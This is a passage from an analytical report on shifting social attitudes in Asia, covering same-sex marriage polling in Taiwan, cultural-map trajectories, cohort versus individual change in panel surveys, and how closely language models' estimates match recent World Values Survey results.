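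Lin links the fall to the campaign against the change. Religious groups and parents' organizations formed alliances from 2013 onward, bought television advertisements and newspaper front pages, and founded a political party in 2015. An experiment from before the 2018 local elections suggests that the opponents' arguments could work quickly. Taiwan Insight's *The Public's View on Same-Sex Marriage Legalisation* (2020) reports that support dropped sharply when the question mentioned their claim that same-sex marriage threatens traditional families. The drop was especially large among supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party. Describing the law as a sign of Taiwan's progressiveness hardly raised support. In a November 2018 referendum, 72 percent of voters wanted the Civil Code to reserve marriage for a man and a woman.

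Support in the government's yearly survey was lowest, at 37.4 percent, in the year when the opposition campaign was at its height. It rose rapidly to 60.4 percent in 2021, then slowly to 60.9 in 2022 and 62.6 in 2023. It jumped to 69.1 in 2024 and edged up to 69.9 in 2025. Taiwan News (2023) gives the 2023 figure and a 1.7-point rise from the year before, which implies the 2022 figure.

Much of the jump in support after 2019 looks like a recovery from the campaign. Support almost doubled from its 2018 level, which makes the law's effect seem large. But support in 2025 was 15.8 points above the 54.1 percent of 2012, a rise of about 1.2 points per year, which is slower than the 2.0 points per year between 1991 and 2012. The 1.2-point rate is approximate because the two surveys differ in method.

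The answers on adoption support this reading. In 2018, when 37.4 percent supported same-sex marriage, about 54 percent of respondents in the same government survey said same-sex couples should be able to adopt. People with a deep objection to gay families would be unlikely to accept adoption more readily than marriage, so the gap probably arose because marriage, unlike adoption, had become the subject of a political fight. By 2025, support for adoption had risen about 24 points to 78 percent, while support for marriage had risen 32 points.

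The Taiwan Equality Campaign's yearly poll, which began in 2020, has consistently found much lower support for same-sex marriage than the government's poll. According to Taipei Times (2024), support in the campaign's poll rose from about 41 percent in 2020 to 56.5 percent in 2024, while opposition fell from 48.7 to 36.9 percent. The government's 2024 figure for support, published one week earlier, was 12.6 points higher, compared with a gap of 11.5 points in 2020. Support rose at a similar rate in both polls, by 4.2 points per year in the government's and 3.9 in the campaign's.

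Both have been roughly flat since 2024. The Taipei Times reported the campaign's April 2026 figure as 54.3 percent, the same as in 2025. The campaign's 2026 report, *A Recovery in Support?*, warns that support may be nearing a plateau.

Some of the gap between the two probably comes from who takes part. The Taiwan Equality Campaign's *Taiwan's Annual Social Attitude Survey* (2025) reports that 18,911 landline calls and 8,105 mobile calls produced 1,083 interviews, about four per hundred calls. Weighting can correct such a sample for age, sex and region, but not for any tendency of more liberal people to answer polls. The sponsor may matter too, since some people may hesitate to criticize a government policy to an interviewer calling on the government's behalf. Pew's telephone survey in the summer of 2023 found 45 percent in favor and 43 percent opposed, with support 18 points below the government's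 result from that spring.

A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own that the law caused the change. The same rise could come from a trend already under way, a recovery from an unusually low starting point, or another event in the same years. Several yearly readings from before 2019 would help separate these explanations, but the government series has only one, from 2018. The law also came in stages. According to The Diplomat's *Has Taiwanese Public Opinion on Same-Sex Marriage Changed* (2020), the 2019 version gave same-sex couples fewer adoption rights than heterosexual couples and excluded many couples with a foreign partner. The legislature widened same-sex couples' adoption rights in May 2023, and the government survey then recorded its 6.5-point rise, which could be an effect of the amendment or a coincidence.

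South Korea, which has no such law, can serve as a rough comparison. Between 2021 and 2025 support rose by 9.5 points in Taiwan and fell by five in South Korea. That fits the idea that legalization increases support, but Taiwan's support was growing fast before it had a law, and the two countries differ in many other ways, including the strength of conservative Protestant churches. South Korea also had a smaller legal change in July 2024, when its Supreme Court ruled that a same-sex partner can be a dependent for health insurance. In the next Hankook Research survey support was three points lower and opposition five points higher, so the ruling did not start a shift like Taiwan's.

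One early study points to a backlash. *Shifting perceptions of same-sex marriage in Taiwan* (2020) found that nearly one in five respondents said they had changed their view since legalization, and that most of them had become more opposed. The government survey, however, recorded a 15-point rise in support between 2018 and 2020. Both could be right if people who turned against the law remembered changing their minds, while those who came to accept it thought they always had. Only interviews with the same people before and after the law could settle this.

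Views of the law also changed more than some related attitudes. In the Taiwan Equality Campaign's polls, about 60 percent of people accept two women kissing in public and about 50 percent accept two men doing so, and neither figure has risen since 2022. Support for adoption was 67.4 percent in the campaign's *2022 婚姻平權社會態度民意調查* (2022) and 67.2 percent in its 2026 poll. Acceptance of children learning about LGBTQ+ people at school rose from 53 percent in 2020 to 70 percent in 2021 and has gained only about five points since. A change in the survey may explain part of the 17-point rise, which is unusually large for one year.

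By contrast, the share of respondents in the government survey who would let transgender people change the gender on their identity documents without surgery fell from 47.4 percent in 2024 to 40.6 percent in 2025, according to the Taipei Times. The same survey found that 58.3 percent thought women were better suited than men to raising children, which has been the majority view for three years, although 96.3 percent thought husbands and wives should share household decisions.

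Thailand could provide a cleaner test than Taiwan. Its same-sex marriage law took effect in January 2025. The lower house had approved it by 400 votes to 10, so there was no long opposition campaign to push support down first. Pew found 60 percent of Thai adults in favor in 2022, and the World Values Survey's latest interviews there also came before the law. Pew or the World Values Survey would need to ask Thais the same question again, ideally more than once, because the first two years in Taiwan gave a misleading idea of the long-term speed of change.

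### How the cultural map works

Answers to a single survey question can change for reasons specific to that question, so researchers often combine many questions into one measure. The best-known example is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey answers. The version that Daryani and colleagues use has thirteen components drawn from ten survey questions. One question asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and four of the qualities offered count as separate components.

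Eight components form the scale from traditional to secular-rational values: the importance of God, pride in one's country, respect for authority, whether abortion is justifiable, and four qualities for children to learn (independence, determination, religious faith and obedience). The other five form the scale from survival to self-expression values: happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether people put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices.

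The calculation has four steps:

1. Find a country's average answer to each question in one wave.
2. Subtract the average for all respondents in the survey and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. On homosexuality, where answers run from 1 to 10, the overall average is 3.58 and the standard deviation 3.21, so a country that averages 5.0 scores 0.44.
3. Reverse the sign where necessary, so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive.
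4. Average the eight scores on one scale and the five on the other. The two results are the country's position.

Most countries lie within 0.7 units of the center on each scale, and the average distance from the center is 0.40. Because every component has the same weight, one issue can't move a country far on the map. If Taiwan's average answer on homosexuality rose by a full point and nothing else changed, Taiwan would move by only 0.06 units. The map is therefore poorly suited to detecting a rapid change like the one on same-sex marriage, though a single campaign is also less able to distort it.

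Daryani and colleagues tracked 40 countries across three or four waves between about 1999 and 2023. They calculated each country's speed by adding up the distances between successive waves and dividing by the number of decades. They classed countries that moved less than 0.13 units per decade as stable. The Philippines, at 0.086, was the only one in East or Southeast Asia. Japan moved 0.147 units per decade and Singapore 0.131. The average country is 0.40 units from the center, a distance that would take about 27 years to cover at Japan's speed and about 47 at the Philippines' speed.

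For the other countries, they divided the straight-line distance between the first and last positions by the total distance covered. The ratio is 1 for a country that never changes direction and close to 0 for one that ends near where it began. They recalculated it 2,000 times from random redraws of the survey respondents and classified a country only if nearly all the results gave the same classification.

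Taiwan (2006 to 2019) and Thailand (2007 to 2018) each moved in one direction, while India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea turned back on at least one scale. India's direction reversed almost completely around 2012, on both scales. Indonesia turned back around 2006, only on the traditional to secular scale. Japan (around 2010) and South Korea (around 2005) turned back less sharply, and only on the survival to self-expression scale. South Korea's turn was also small, since the movements before and after it total only 0.16 units, compared with 0.37 for India.

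China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam fit neither pattern clearly. The team first classed Vietnam as a reversal, but withdrew the label because a second index of values, which Welzel built from different questions, showed it moving in almost a straight line. China's path is based on only ten of the thirteen components, because the questions on God, religious faith as a quality for children, and petitions are each missing from at least one wave. Hong Kong lacks two components and Singapore one.

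Small changes in the data or the threshold could change these labels. Singapore missed the stable group by 0.001 units, and both it and Japan would join that group if the threshold were 0.16. Japan only just qualified as a reversal. Sampling error also tends to lengthen a path, because random variation between waves adds distance even when a society has not changed. With three or four readings in two decades, a turn depends on a single wave, as Japan's brief apparent religious revival of the 1970s did. The firmest results are that Taiwan and Thailand each differ from the Philippines, and that India turned sharply.

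The data on these trends end between 2018 and 2020, except for India, where they run to 2023. Language models reproduce the trends only in part (see the later section).

### Whether Asia follows the West

*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Within world regions, however, countries had become more alike. The overall divergence is evidence against global convergence, the broader idea behind the common expectation that Asian countries will adopt the social attitudes of Western Europe and North America some decades later, as they grow richer.

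Countries can diverge while moving in the same direction. If acceptance of homosexuality rises from 30 to 70 percent in one country and from 10 to 20 percent in another, both become more liberal, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 50. Something like this seems to have happened, because Daryani and colleagues find that nearly every country in their sample drifted toward secular and self-expression values over the whole period. A forecast that an Asian country will follow the West is therefore more likely to be right about the direction than about the speed.

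The Asian figures show why the speed of change is so hard to guess. In Pew's surveys, acceptance of homosexuality rose in all five Asian countries in the table, by 0.5 to 4.4 points per year. India's rate, the fastest, rests on two readings on either side of the Supreme Court's 2018 decision to decriminalize gay sex, so it is a poor basis for long-term projections. Views within East Asia also don't seem to be converging. The gap between the Taiwanese government's figure on support for same-sex marriage and Hankook's grew from 24 points in 2021 to 39 in 2025. The two surveys word the question differently, so the size of the gap means little, but a change in method would have to be large to produce the 15-point increase.

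The Western trend isn't steady either. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 26 countries and found that 66 percent of people supported same-sex marriage or some other legal recognition for same-sex couples, down three points from 2025. A forecast that Asia will follow the West therefore means something different now than it did in 2015.

### Answers people are reluctant to give

All these figures come from what people tell a stranger, and many people have a reason to hide their views on sexuality and family life. A constant distortion would affect the level of the results more than the speed of change, as with the word "religion", but people's reluctance to speak openly usually changes along with opinion. When a view is unpopular, some of those who hold it keep quiet, and they speak up once it becomes respectable, so polls overstate how fast opinion changed. People on the losing side may then go quiet,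 which exaggerates the change further.

Taiwan's early figures allow a partial check. In 1991, 30 percent of respondents took no position on same-sex marriage. Even if all of them secretly supported it, and nobody who took no position in 2012 did, support still rose by 12.6 points from 41.5 percent in 1991. So support almost certainly grew, but the rate before 2012 could have been anywhere from 0.6 points per year to more than the 2.0 in the table. This calculation doesn't account for people who gave false answers.

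The pressure can also make answers more liberal. An Indian woman who thinks a husband is justified in hitting his wife for neglecting the children might guess that an educated interviewer disapproves, and say no. If more women learned over the years which answer was expected, that would explain part of the fall from 54 to 45 percent. It would still be a change in social norms, though a smaller one than the figures suggest.

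Web surveys should reduce any effect an interviewer has on people's answers, but the available comparisons are hard to interpret. In 2023, Pew found 41 percent support for same-sex marriage in South Korea by telephone, while Hankook Research found 31 percent on the web. Some Koreans may give a more tolerant answer to an interviewer than in a web survey. But Hankook also offers a "don't know" option, which 16 percent chose, and some of them might have leaned toward support if pressed.

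A more direct tool is the list experiment. Researchers give half the sample a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Nobody reveals an opinion on any single item, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, that share is 40 percent. With a thousand respondents, however, the margin of error is commonly around 12 points, so a list experiment can show that a reported level of agreement is badly wrong but can't track a change of one or two points per year.

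## Do people change their minds, or do generations replace one another?

A ten-point rise in a repeated survey can come from people changing their minds or from cohort replacement, in which younger people with different views replace older people who die. Replacement is limited by how fast people die and come of age. In an aging society, newcomers replace roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of adults each year. If acceptance of something is 30 points higher among the newcomers than among the people who die, overall acceptance rises by less than half a point per year. Even a 60-point gap, which would be very large, would add at most 0.9 points per year.

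Some of the changes in the last two sections happened too fast for generational replacement to explain them. Taiwan's government survey recorded a 23-point rise in support for same-sex marriage between 2018 and 2021, a period in which new adults replaced fewer than 5 percent of the adult population. Even if every new adult had been in favor and everyone who died had been opposed, replacement would have contributed less than five of the 23 points. The rest came from people who gave a different answer than they would have given three years earlier.

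The decline of religion in South Korea is slower, but replacement probably doesn't explain most of it either. About 3.2 million South Koreans died between the 2015 and 2025 censuses, about 6 percent of the population. If all of them had been religious and no child born since had a religion, replacement would account for about six points of the nine-percentage-point decline. If, more realistically, 60 percent of the dead and a quarter of the children had a religion, it would account for about two. So most of the decline probably comes from people who had a religion in 2015 and no longer report one.

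### Separating the two in a repeated survey

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a simple way to estimate how much each process contributes. An analyst pools the respondents from every wave and fits a regression, a formula that predicts each person's answer from the year of the interview and the person's year of birth:

answer = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The number b is the yearly change in attitudes among people born at the same time, and c is the difference in attitudes between people born a year apart and interviewed in the same year. Multiplying b by the number of years between the first and last waves gives the contribution of people changing their minds. Multiplying c by the rise in the respondents' average birth year gives the contribution of generational replacement.

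In an invented example, support for a policy rises by 0.2 points per survey year among people of the same generation, and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Over 20 years, the average birth year rises by 16. People changing their minds account for 0.2 × 20 = 4 points of the increase, and generational replacement accounts for 0.5 × 16 = 8 points, for a total of 12.

The average birth year rises by 16 rather than 20 because the average respondent in this invented population is four years older at the end. Aging slows replacement in the same way in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where low birth rates make each new generation smaller than the last. The method also assumes that both effects follow straight lines. A single line through Taiwan's polls from 1991 to 2025 would show a steady climb and hide the slump of 2018 and the recovery after it.

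Mason and Wolfinger (2001), in *Cohort Analysis*, describe a rougher method that needs no regression. They put the answers in a table with age groups down the side and survey years across the top. Each row compares different people who were the same age in different years. Each diagonal follows one generation, since people in their 20s in 1973 were in their 30s in 1983. News reports usually compare along a row. In Gallup Korea's polls, people in their 20s were much less religious in 2025 than in 2004, but the 2004 group was in its 40s by 2025, and the comparison doesn't show whether its members had left their religion.

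The same problem affects the South Korean census, where the religious share fell by more than ten points in every age group. Most people in their 40s in 2025 had been in their 30s in 2015, and younger Koreans were already less religious then. Part of the drop in each age group therefore comes from a less religious generation replacing an older one, and only the rest comes from individuals becoming less religious.

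### Why age, period and generation can't be fully separated

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* distinguishes three causes of change. Age effects come from moving through life, period effects from the events of particular years, and cohort effects from one generation replacing another that had different characteristics. Firebaugh's formula has only two numbers for these three causes. Adding a third would not separate them, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third.

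At least two different explanations fit the invented example. In one, aging has no effect, each later birth year adds 0.5 points of support, and the climate of opinion adds 0.2 points per year. In the other, generations don't differ, people lose 0.5 points of support for each year they age, and the climate of opinion adds 0.7 points per year. Both predict the same result for every age group in every year, so no amount of data from that survey can show which is right.

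The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts if the climate of opinion stops changing. If generations differ, generational replacement will keep raising support by about 0.4 points per year. If they don't, support will begin to fall by about 0.1 points per year because the population is still aging. To choose between the explanations, researchers need outside knowledge, such as evidence on whether people become more conservative on that question as they get older.

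There is some evidence that age affects religion in Asia. The Taiwan Youth Project surveyed the same young people at about 18, in their last year of high school, and again at about 22. Lin Pen-hsuan, Yi Chin-chun and Lin Yen-wen found that far fewer of them had a religion at 18 than their parents' generation, but clearly more had one at 22. Most of the movement was toward folk religion. A single survey of the 18-year-olds and their parents would have overstated the decline between generations.

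Age can also change what people are willing to report. Hoover and Xu (2024), in *Do political affiliation and economic wellbeing thwart religious identification in China?*, studied members of the Chinese Communist Party, which forbids them to hold religious beliefs. In repeated surveys from 2005 to 2015, religious identification rose steadily with age among people outside the party. Among members, it stayed flat through their working lives and then jumped around retirement, when their party files move from the workplace to a neighborhood committee that doesn't monitor them in the same way. Some of these retirees had probably been religious for years, so an analyst who knew only their ages and answers might wrongly conclude that they had become religious at retirement.

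Studies that estimate the separate effects of age, period and generation have to add an assumption, so their results are less certain than they look. *Changing Religious Affiliation in the Chinese Mainland* applied such models to the Chinese General Social Survey from 2006 to 2021 and found a religious revival among people born in the 1960s, but none among younger generations. Those born in the 1960s were children or teenagers during the Cultural Revolution and young adults when the state relaxed its controls. The differences between generations were larger for Christianity than for Buddhism. A generational effect is plausible, but people born in the 1960s were also entering their 50s during the survey years, an age when many Chinese become more religious.

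### What panels in Asia have found

Panel studies avoid part of this problem, and Asia has several large ones. Most began as studies of income, health or work, and few have asked about values in the same words more than twice.

Peking University's China Family Panel Studies re-interviews mostly the same people every two years, with about 35,000 adults in each wave. Pew Research Center used the four waves from 2012 to 2018 in its report on religion in China, but found it hard to measure change with them because the questions kept changing. Respondents answered questions about which religion they belonged to in 2012 and 2016, belief in gods in 2014, and belief in particular deities in 2018. Religious affiliation was also missing for about 10 percent of respondents in 2016.

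Two waves therefore give comparable readings of affiliation. Chen, Zhao and Wang (2020), in *The effect of religious belief on Chinese elderly health*, used them to test whether becoming religious improves older people's health, and found that it didn't. They studied 4,022 people aged 60 and over who had reported no religion in 2012. By 2016, 350 of them (8.7 percent) reported one, which is more than 2 percent a year in an age group thought to have fixed views. The study left out people who were religious in 2012, so it can't show how many people stopped reporting a religion.

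*Fluidity of Faith* (2022) covers Chinese adults in the same years and argues that the apparent rise in religiosity hides a great deal of individual change. These changes were related to people's circumstances. Richer households and people who reported unfair treatment by the government were more religious on every measure, while people with health problems considered religion more important but were no more likely to identify with a religion or practice one.

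The Indonesia Family Life Survey asked more than 20,000 adults in 2007, and again in 2014, whether they would accept someone of another faith living in their village or neighborhood, renting a room in their house, marrying a relative or child of theirs, or building a place of worship nearby. Acceptance fell between the two waves. People with higher incomes and more education were more tolerant, and those who described themselves as more religious were less tolerant.

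People who finished secondary school under the New Order, the Suharto regime that ended in 1998, were also more tolerant than those who finished later. That could be a lasting effect of schooling, in which case generational replacement will keep pushing tolerance down as these people die. But they are older too, and two survey waves aren't enough to separate the effect of schooling from that of age.

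The India Human Development Survey has followed more than 40,000 households since 2004–05, with further rounds in 2011–12 and 2022–24. Its *Data for Development* (2026) reports that family norms are shifting and that women have gained education and a greater voice within their families, though not equality. The survey could show whether individual women have changed, but the published comparisons mostly don't use it that way. *It's not social constraints or access anymore*, from NCAER, the research council that helps run the survey, compares generations by looking at women who were 20 to 29 in each wave. A woman who was 25 in 2011–12 was too old to be included in 2022–24.

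The survey's wording also makes it harder to tell whether women changed their minds. In its first two rounds, the survey asked women whether husbands in their community usually beat their wives for reasons such as going out without permission, but not whether they thought a husband was justified in doing so. A change in a woman's answer could therefore reflect her neighbors' behavior rather than her own views.

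The University of Tokyo has interviewed the same adults in Japan every year since 2007, starting with people aged 20 to 40. According to *Marriage intentions, desires, and pathways to later and less marriage in Japan*, the panel asks unmarried people whether they want to marry, with five possible answers from "I definitely want to marry" to "I don't want to marry". It has nine yearly answers from one person, far more than the Chinese or Indonesian panels, but the question is about the person's own life. Someone can stop wanting to marry because of a job or a failed relationship without changing their view of marriage as an institution.

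The group of people answering also changes. Those who marry are no longer asked about their desire to marry, and they are likely to be the ones who wanted it most. The average desire to marry among the remaining singles can therefore fall from year to year even if none of them changes their mind. To detect changes of mind, *Job characteristics, marital intentions, and partner-seeking actions* compares each single person's answers with their earlier ones.

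The Korean Longitudinal Survey of Women and Families has followed about 10,000 women since 2007, and Taiwan's Panel Study of Family Dynamics has followed adults since 1999. Both include questions about family roles, so they are well suited to looking for individual change behind the national trends on marriage and divorce. Studying individual change around Taiwan's 2019 marriage law would require the same people's answers about same-sex marriage from both before and after it.

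### Why panels can find too much change

People who give different answers in two survey waves often haven't changed their minds. They may have misread the question, guessed, or picked a different option on a different day. A relative may also have answered for them, which the Chinese panel allows for questions that aren't about attitudes. If nobody in a population changed their mind, but 5 percent of answers to a yes-or-no question were wrong in each wave, 9.5 percent of people would appear to have switched.

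The Chinese result is about that size. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Chinese adults with a religion has been roughly one in ten since 2010, with no clear trend. If ten of 100 older people were religious and 8.7 percent of the other 90 took up a religion within four years, there would be about eight new believers. Eight of the original ten would then have to give up religion to keep the total the same. Turnover on that scale is hard to believe. Many of the 350 more likely burned incense and visited temples in both years and were unsure both times whether that counted as belonging to a religion.

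Random errors make more people appear to switch, but they mostly cancel out in the national average because they go in both directions. The fall in tolerance in Indonesia is therefore better evidence of real change than the number of new believers in China.

People who drop out of a panel cause a different problem. If religious people are easier to find again than others, the religious share of the panel rises without anyone converting. Dropout can also hide real change, because studies like Chen's, which keep only people present in both waves, miss any change among those who left. The Japanese panel added new respondents in its fifth wave to limit the problem. Repeated interviews can also affect respondents, who may form firmer opinions because interviewers keep asking for them.

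A third wave makes it possible to separate real change from random answers. Someone who says no in the first wave and yes in the second may have changed their mind, or one of the two answers may have been a mistake. People who really changed will usually say yes again in the third wave. Among those who made a mistake, either answer is equally likely to be the wrong one, so about half will say yes in the third wave and half will go back to no. The number who really changed is therefore roughly the number who say yes again minus the number who go back to no.

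### Settled views or continuing revision

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed three samples of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times at two-year intervals. They compared two models of how people form opinions. In the active updating model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it to new experiences, and the adjustment lasts. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency acquired early in life, and any departure from it is temporary.

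If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it is more recent. If their views are settled, both answers should predict it equally well. The method estimates a weight, φ, which is 0.5 when both answers count equally and approaches 1 when only the more recent one matters.

Most of the 183 questions had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6. On whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two waves. If their views were settled, about 129 of them would have kept the new answer in the third wave, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, who seem to have made a lasting change. About 40 percent of the questions showed no lasting change, including most of those on gender, family and race, and no question showed it in more than 5 percent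 of people. On some other questions, including those on political views and trust in people, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a follow-up, used a different statistical method to test each question separately in each of the three samples, 536 tests in all. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of the tests and the updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were unclear. The settled model fitted better in 89 percent of the tests on gender views. For religious behavior, such as going to church, half of the tests showed updating.

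All six questions on gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change in years when leading American politicians were coming out in favor of same-sex marriage. Views on legalizing marijuana also moved a long way in the United States, but the panel data suggest this was mainly generational replacement. Habits that involve other people, such as attending church or belonging to a party, showed more lasting change than private opinions, probably because new friends help keep a new habit going.

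The method makes the evidence for settled views look stronger than it is. Random errors in the answers push φ toward 0.5, which hides real change. The method also doesn't count a shift of the whole population in one direction as updating, because the equation's constant term absorbs it. If every Taiwanese adult had become equally more favorable to same-sex marriage after 2019, the method would find no updating. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that it is wrong to ask which model is right, and instead measures how much people change. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within people was common but usually small.

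The American results fit the Asian evidence on some subjects, including same-sex marriage and religious practice. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in the United States on prominent issues on which public figures campaigned hard, and same-sex marriage was such an issue in Taiwan. In China, the share of adults who attend religious activities at least a few times a year fell from 11 percent in 2012 to 6 percent in 2018, according to Pew Research Center. Replacement could explain at most two of those five points, even if the people who died had attended twice as often as average and new adults never attended. Official pressure on religion grew in those years, so some people may have stopped attending and others may have stopped admitting that they attended.

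The Taiwanese students who took up a religion between 18 and 22 also fit the settled dispositions model, which expects people to change while they are young. The high rate of religious switching that Pew found in South Korea doesn't contradict the model either, because many people may have switched when they were young. The fall in religious affiliation in the South Korean census is harder to reconcile with it, because it means that many people who were already adults in 2015 had left religion by 2025, or at least stopped reporting one.

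The Asian evidence differs most clearly from the American on gender. In India's National Family Health Survey, women's acceptance of wife-beating fell by seven percentage points between 2015–16 and 2019–21. The survey covers women aged 15 to 49, so about one in eight aged out of that range and was replaced by a teenager in that time. Replacement alone could explain the drop only if acceptance was more than 50 points higher among the women who left than among the girls who joined. A gap that wide is unlikely, so most of the change probably happened among women who were in the age range both times, whether they changed their minds or learned which answer the interviewer expected.

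The American panels cover only eight years in one rich country, where the large changes in women's roles had mostly happened decades earlier. They are good evidence that people rarely revise their views when little around them is changing, but much weaker evidence about societies where incomes, schooling and family life have changed within one generation. Researchers could properly test whether people in such societies revise their views by asking the same question a third time in the Chinese and Indonesian panels.

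### What this means for speed

Generational replacement is slow, but researchers can forecast it decades ahead. Everyone who will be over 20 in 2045 has already been born, and death rates change little from year to year. The main uncertainty is whether today's young adults will keep their present views. In Japan, replacement may explain much of the steady change of 0.9 points per year in attitudes to premarital sex and working mothers, since people born before the war and their grandchildren grew up in very different conditions. In China, if people born after the 1960s are no more religious than those born earlier, replacement won't bring a new religious revival.

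When people change their minds, attitudes can shift quickly, and the shift can stop suddenly or reverse. Support for same-sex marriage in Taiwan reversed direction between 2015 and 2018 and again after the law legalizing it. Generational replacement can't explain these reversals, because the same generations were dying and coming of age throughout. Extending a fast trend is therefore risky. In 2021, a forecast that extended Taiwan's rate of 7.7 points per year would have put support at 91 percent by 2025, but the government's 2025 survey found 69.9 percent.

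## Which year's opinions do language models reflect?

When a prompt names a country but no year, current language models usually give estimates fairly close to that country's latest results in the World Values Survey. They are much worse at showing how opinion changed over time. They understate large changes, miss most reversals and improve very little when the prompt names a year. It is also hard to measure how many years out of date they are. Daryani and colleagues reported a lag of 4.5 to 7 years, but their method would find a lag even in a model that had none.

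### How close models come to the latest survey

Daryani and colleagues tested four models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They gave each model the ten World Values Survey questions behind the cultural map, in English, for 40 countries. Some prompts named no country, some named a country, and some named a country and the year of one of its surveys. The models estimated what share of the population would choose each answer, for example what share of Thais would place homosexuality at each point from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The team repeated every query ten times, averaged the estimates and converted them into a position on the map with the same formula it used for the survey answers.

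The placement error is the distance between that position and the country's position in its latest survey. When the prompt named only the country, the error averaged 0.153 units for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. Placing every country at the center of the map would give an error of about 0.40, so the models' answers reflect a good deal of how countries differ.

The error varied more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the largest errors in the sample were 0.40 for Thailand, 0.35 for South Korea, 0.34 for Japan and 0.31 for Taiwan, compared with 0.11 for the Philippines and 0.09 for Iran. A shortage of text is an unlikely cause, since there is a great deal of Japanese, Korean and Chinese text on the web.

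Outdated information can't explain most of the models' error for Japan either. Japan's responses moved less than 0.3 units in total across four survey waves, over about two decades. A model that repeated Japan's oldest survey would therefore have come closer to the latest one than these models did on average.

Claude's errors in Japan (0.47) and South Korea (0.44) probably have another source. Its estimates for different countries had only 65 percent of the real spread on the scale from traditional to secular-rational values, which causes the largest errors in very secular countries such as these two. Gemini, which didn't understate the differences between countries, was off by 0.26 in Japan and 0.21 in South Korea. But Gemini had the largest error of any model in Thailand, at 0.46, so no single explanation covers all four countries.

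Taiwan shows a different problem. Qwen gave almost the same estimate for Taiwan as for "a population of adults". The two differed by only 0.05 units, while the Taiwan estimate was 0.32 units from Taiwan's survey result.

Three of the models also placed countries too far toward self-expression values, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT and 0.12 for Qwen. The models' average estimate on homosexuality was 4.3 on the ten-point scale, compared with an average of 3.6 among survey respondents, although the two averages weight countries differently.

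### How old the picture is

To estimate which year's opinions the models reflect, the team used answers to prompts that named a country but no year. For each country, it found the survey wave closest to the model's position on the map and called that wave the implicit anchor. If a model's answer for Thailand is closest to the 2013 survey and the latest survey is from 2018, the lag is five years. The calculation covers the 36 countries that moved enough between waves to tell the waves apart.

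| Model | Countries where the newest wave was closest | Mean lag (years) | Median lag (years) | Mean lag (waves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.97 |
| A wave picked at random | 30% | about 8 | | 1.2 |

The lag is never negative, because an estimate can't be matched to a survey newer than the latest one. Random error can therefore produce an average lag even in a model that is up to date. Suppose a country scored 0.10 on one scale in its first survey, 0.20 in its second and 0.30 in its latest, with seven years between surveys. A model's estimates are centered on the latest score but miss it by 0.12, half the time too high and half the time too low. An estimate of 0.42 is closest to the latest survey, so the lag is zero. An estimate of 0.18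 is closest to the second survey, so the lag is seven years. The average lag is 3.5 years. Every model in the study had an average error larger than 0.12.

The last row of the table shows what picking a wave at random for each country would give. Because 14 of the 36 countries have four waves and 22 have three, the average lag would be about 1.2 waves, or roughly eight years, and random picking would choose the newest wave 30 percent of the time. Gemini and Qwen clearly do better than this. GPT does somewhat better, though its result is at the edge of what chance could explain. Claude's result can't be distinguished from random picking, since the newest wave was closest in 13 countries and chance would give about 11.

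A consistent bias can also distort the estimate of which year a model reflects. Most countries moved toward secular and self-expression values over these two decades. A model that overstates how liberal every country is will therefore tend to place countries beyond their positions in the newest survey, and the method will count it as up to date. Qwen placed countries too high on both scales and was the least accurate of the four models, yet it matched the newest wave most often. Claude, Gemini and GPT placed countries slightly too far toward traditional values, which makes these models look more out of date than they may be.

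Average distances are better evidence, because random errors don't push them toward older waves. Gemini's answers were on average 0.155 units from the newest wave, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. GPT's and Qwen's answers follow the same pattern. Claude's answers were about equally far from the two newest waves (0.180 and 0.184) and farther from older ones. All four models' answers therefore reflect fairly recent opinion in most countries. The estimates of 4.5 to 7 years are best read as upper limits, and the actual lag may be much smaller, at least when measured from the latest survey and not from today.

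### Results for single questions

A country's position on the map combines answers to ten questions, so changes on some can cancel out changes on others. Saha and colleagues tested models one question at a time, using ChronoCulture, a set of 10,360 comparisons of old and new survey answers. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models.

They scored each estimate by its distance from the survey result, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that they used for changes in opinion (the normalized Wasserstein distance). For equally spaced answers the formula is:

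distance = (sum of the gaps between cumulative shares) ÷ (number of answers − 1)

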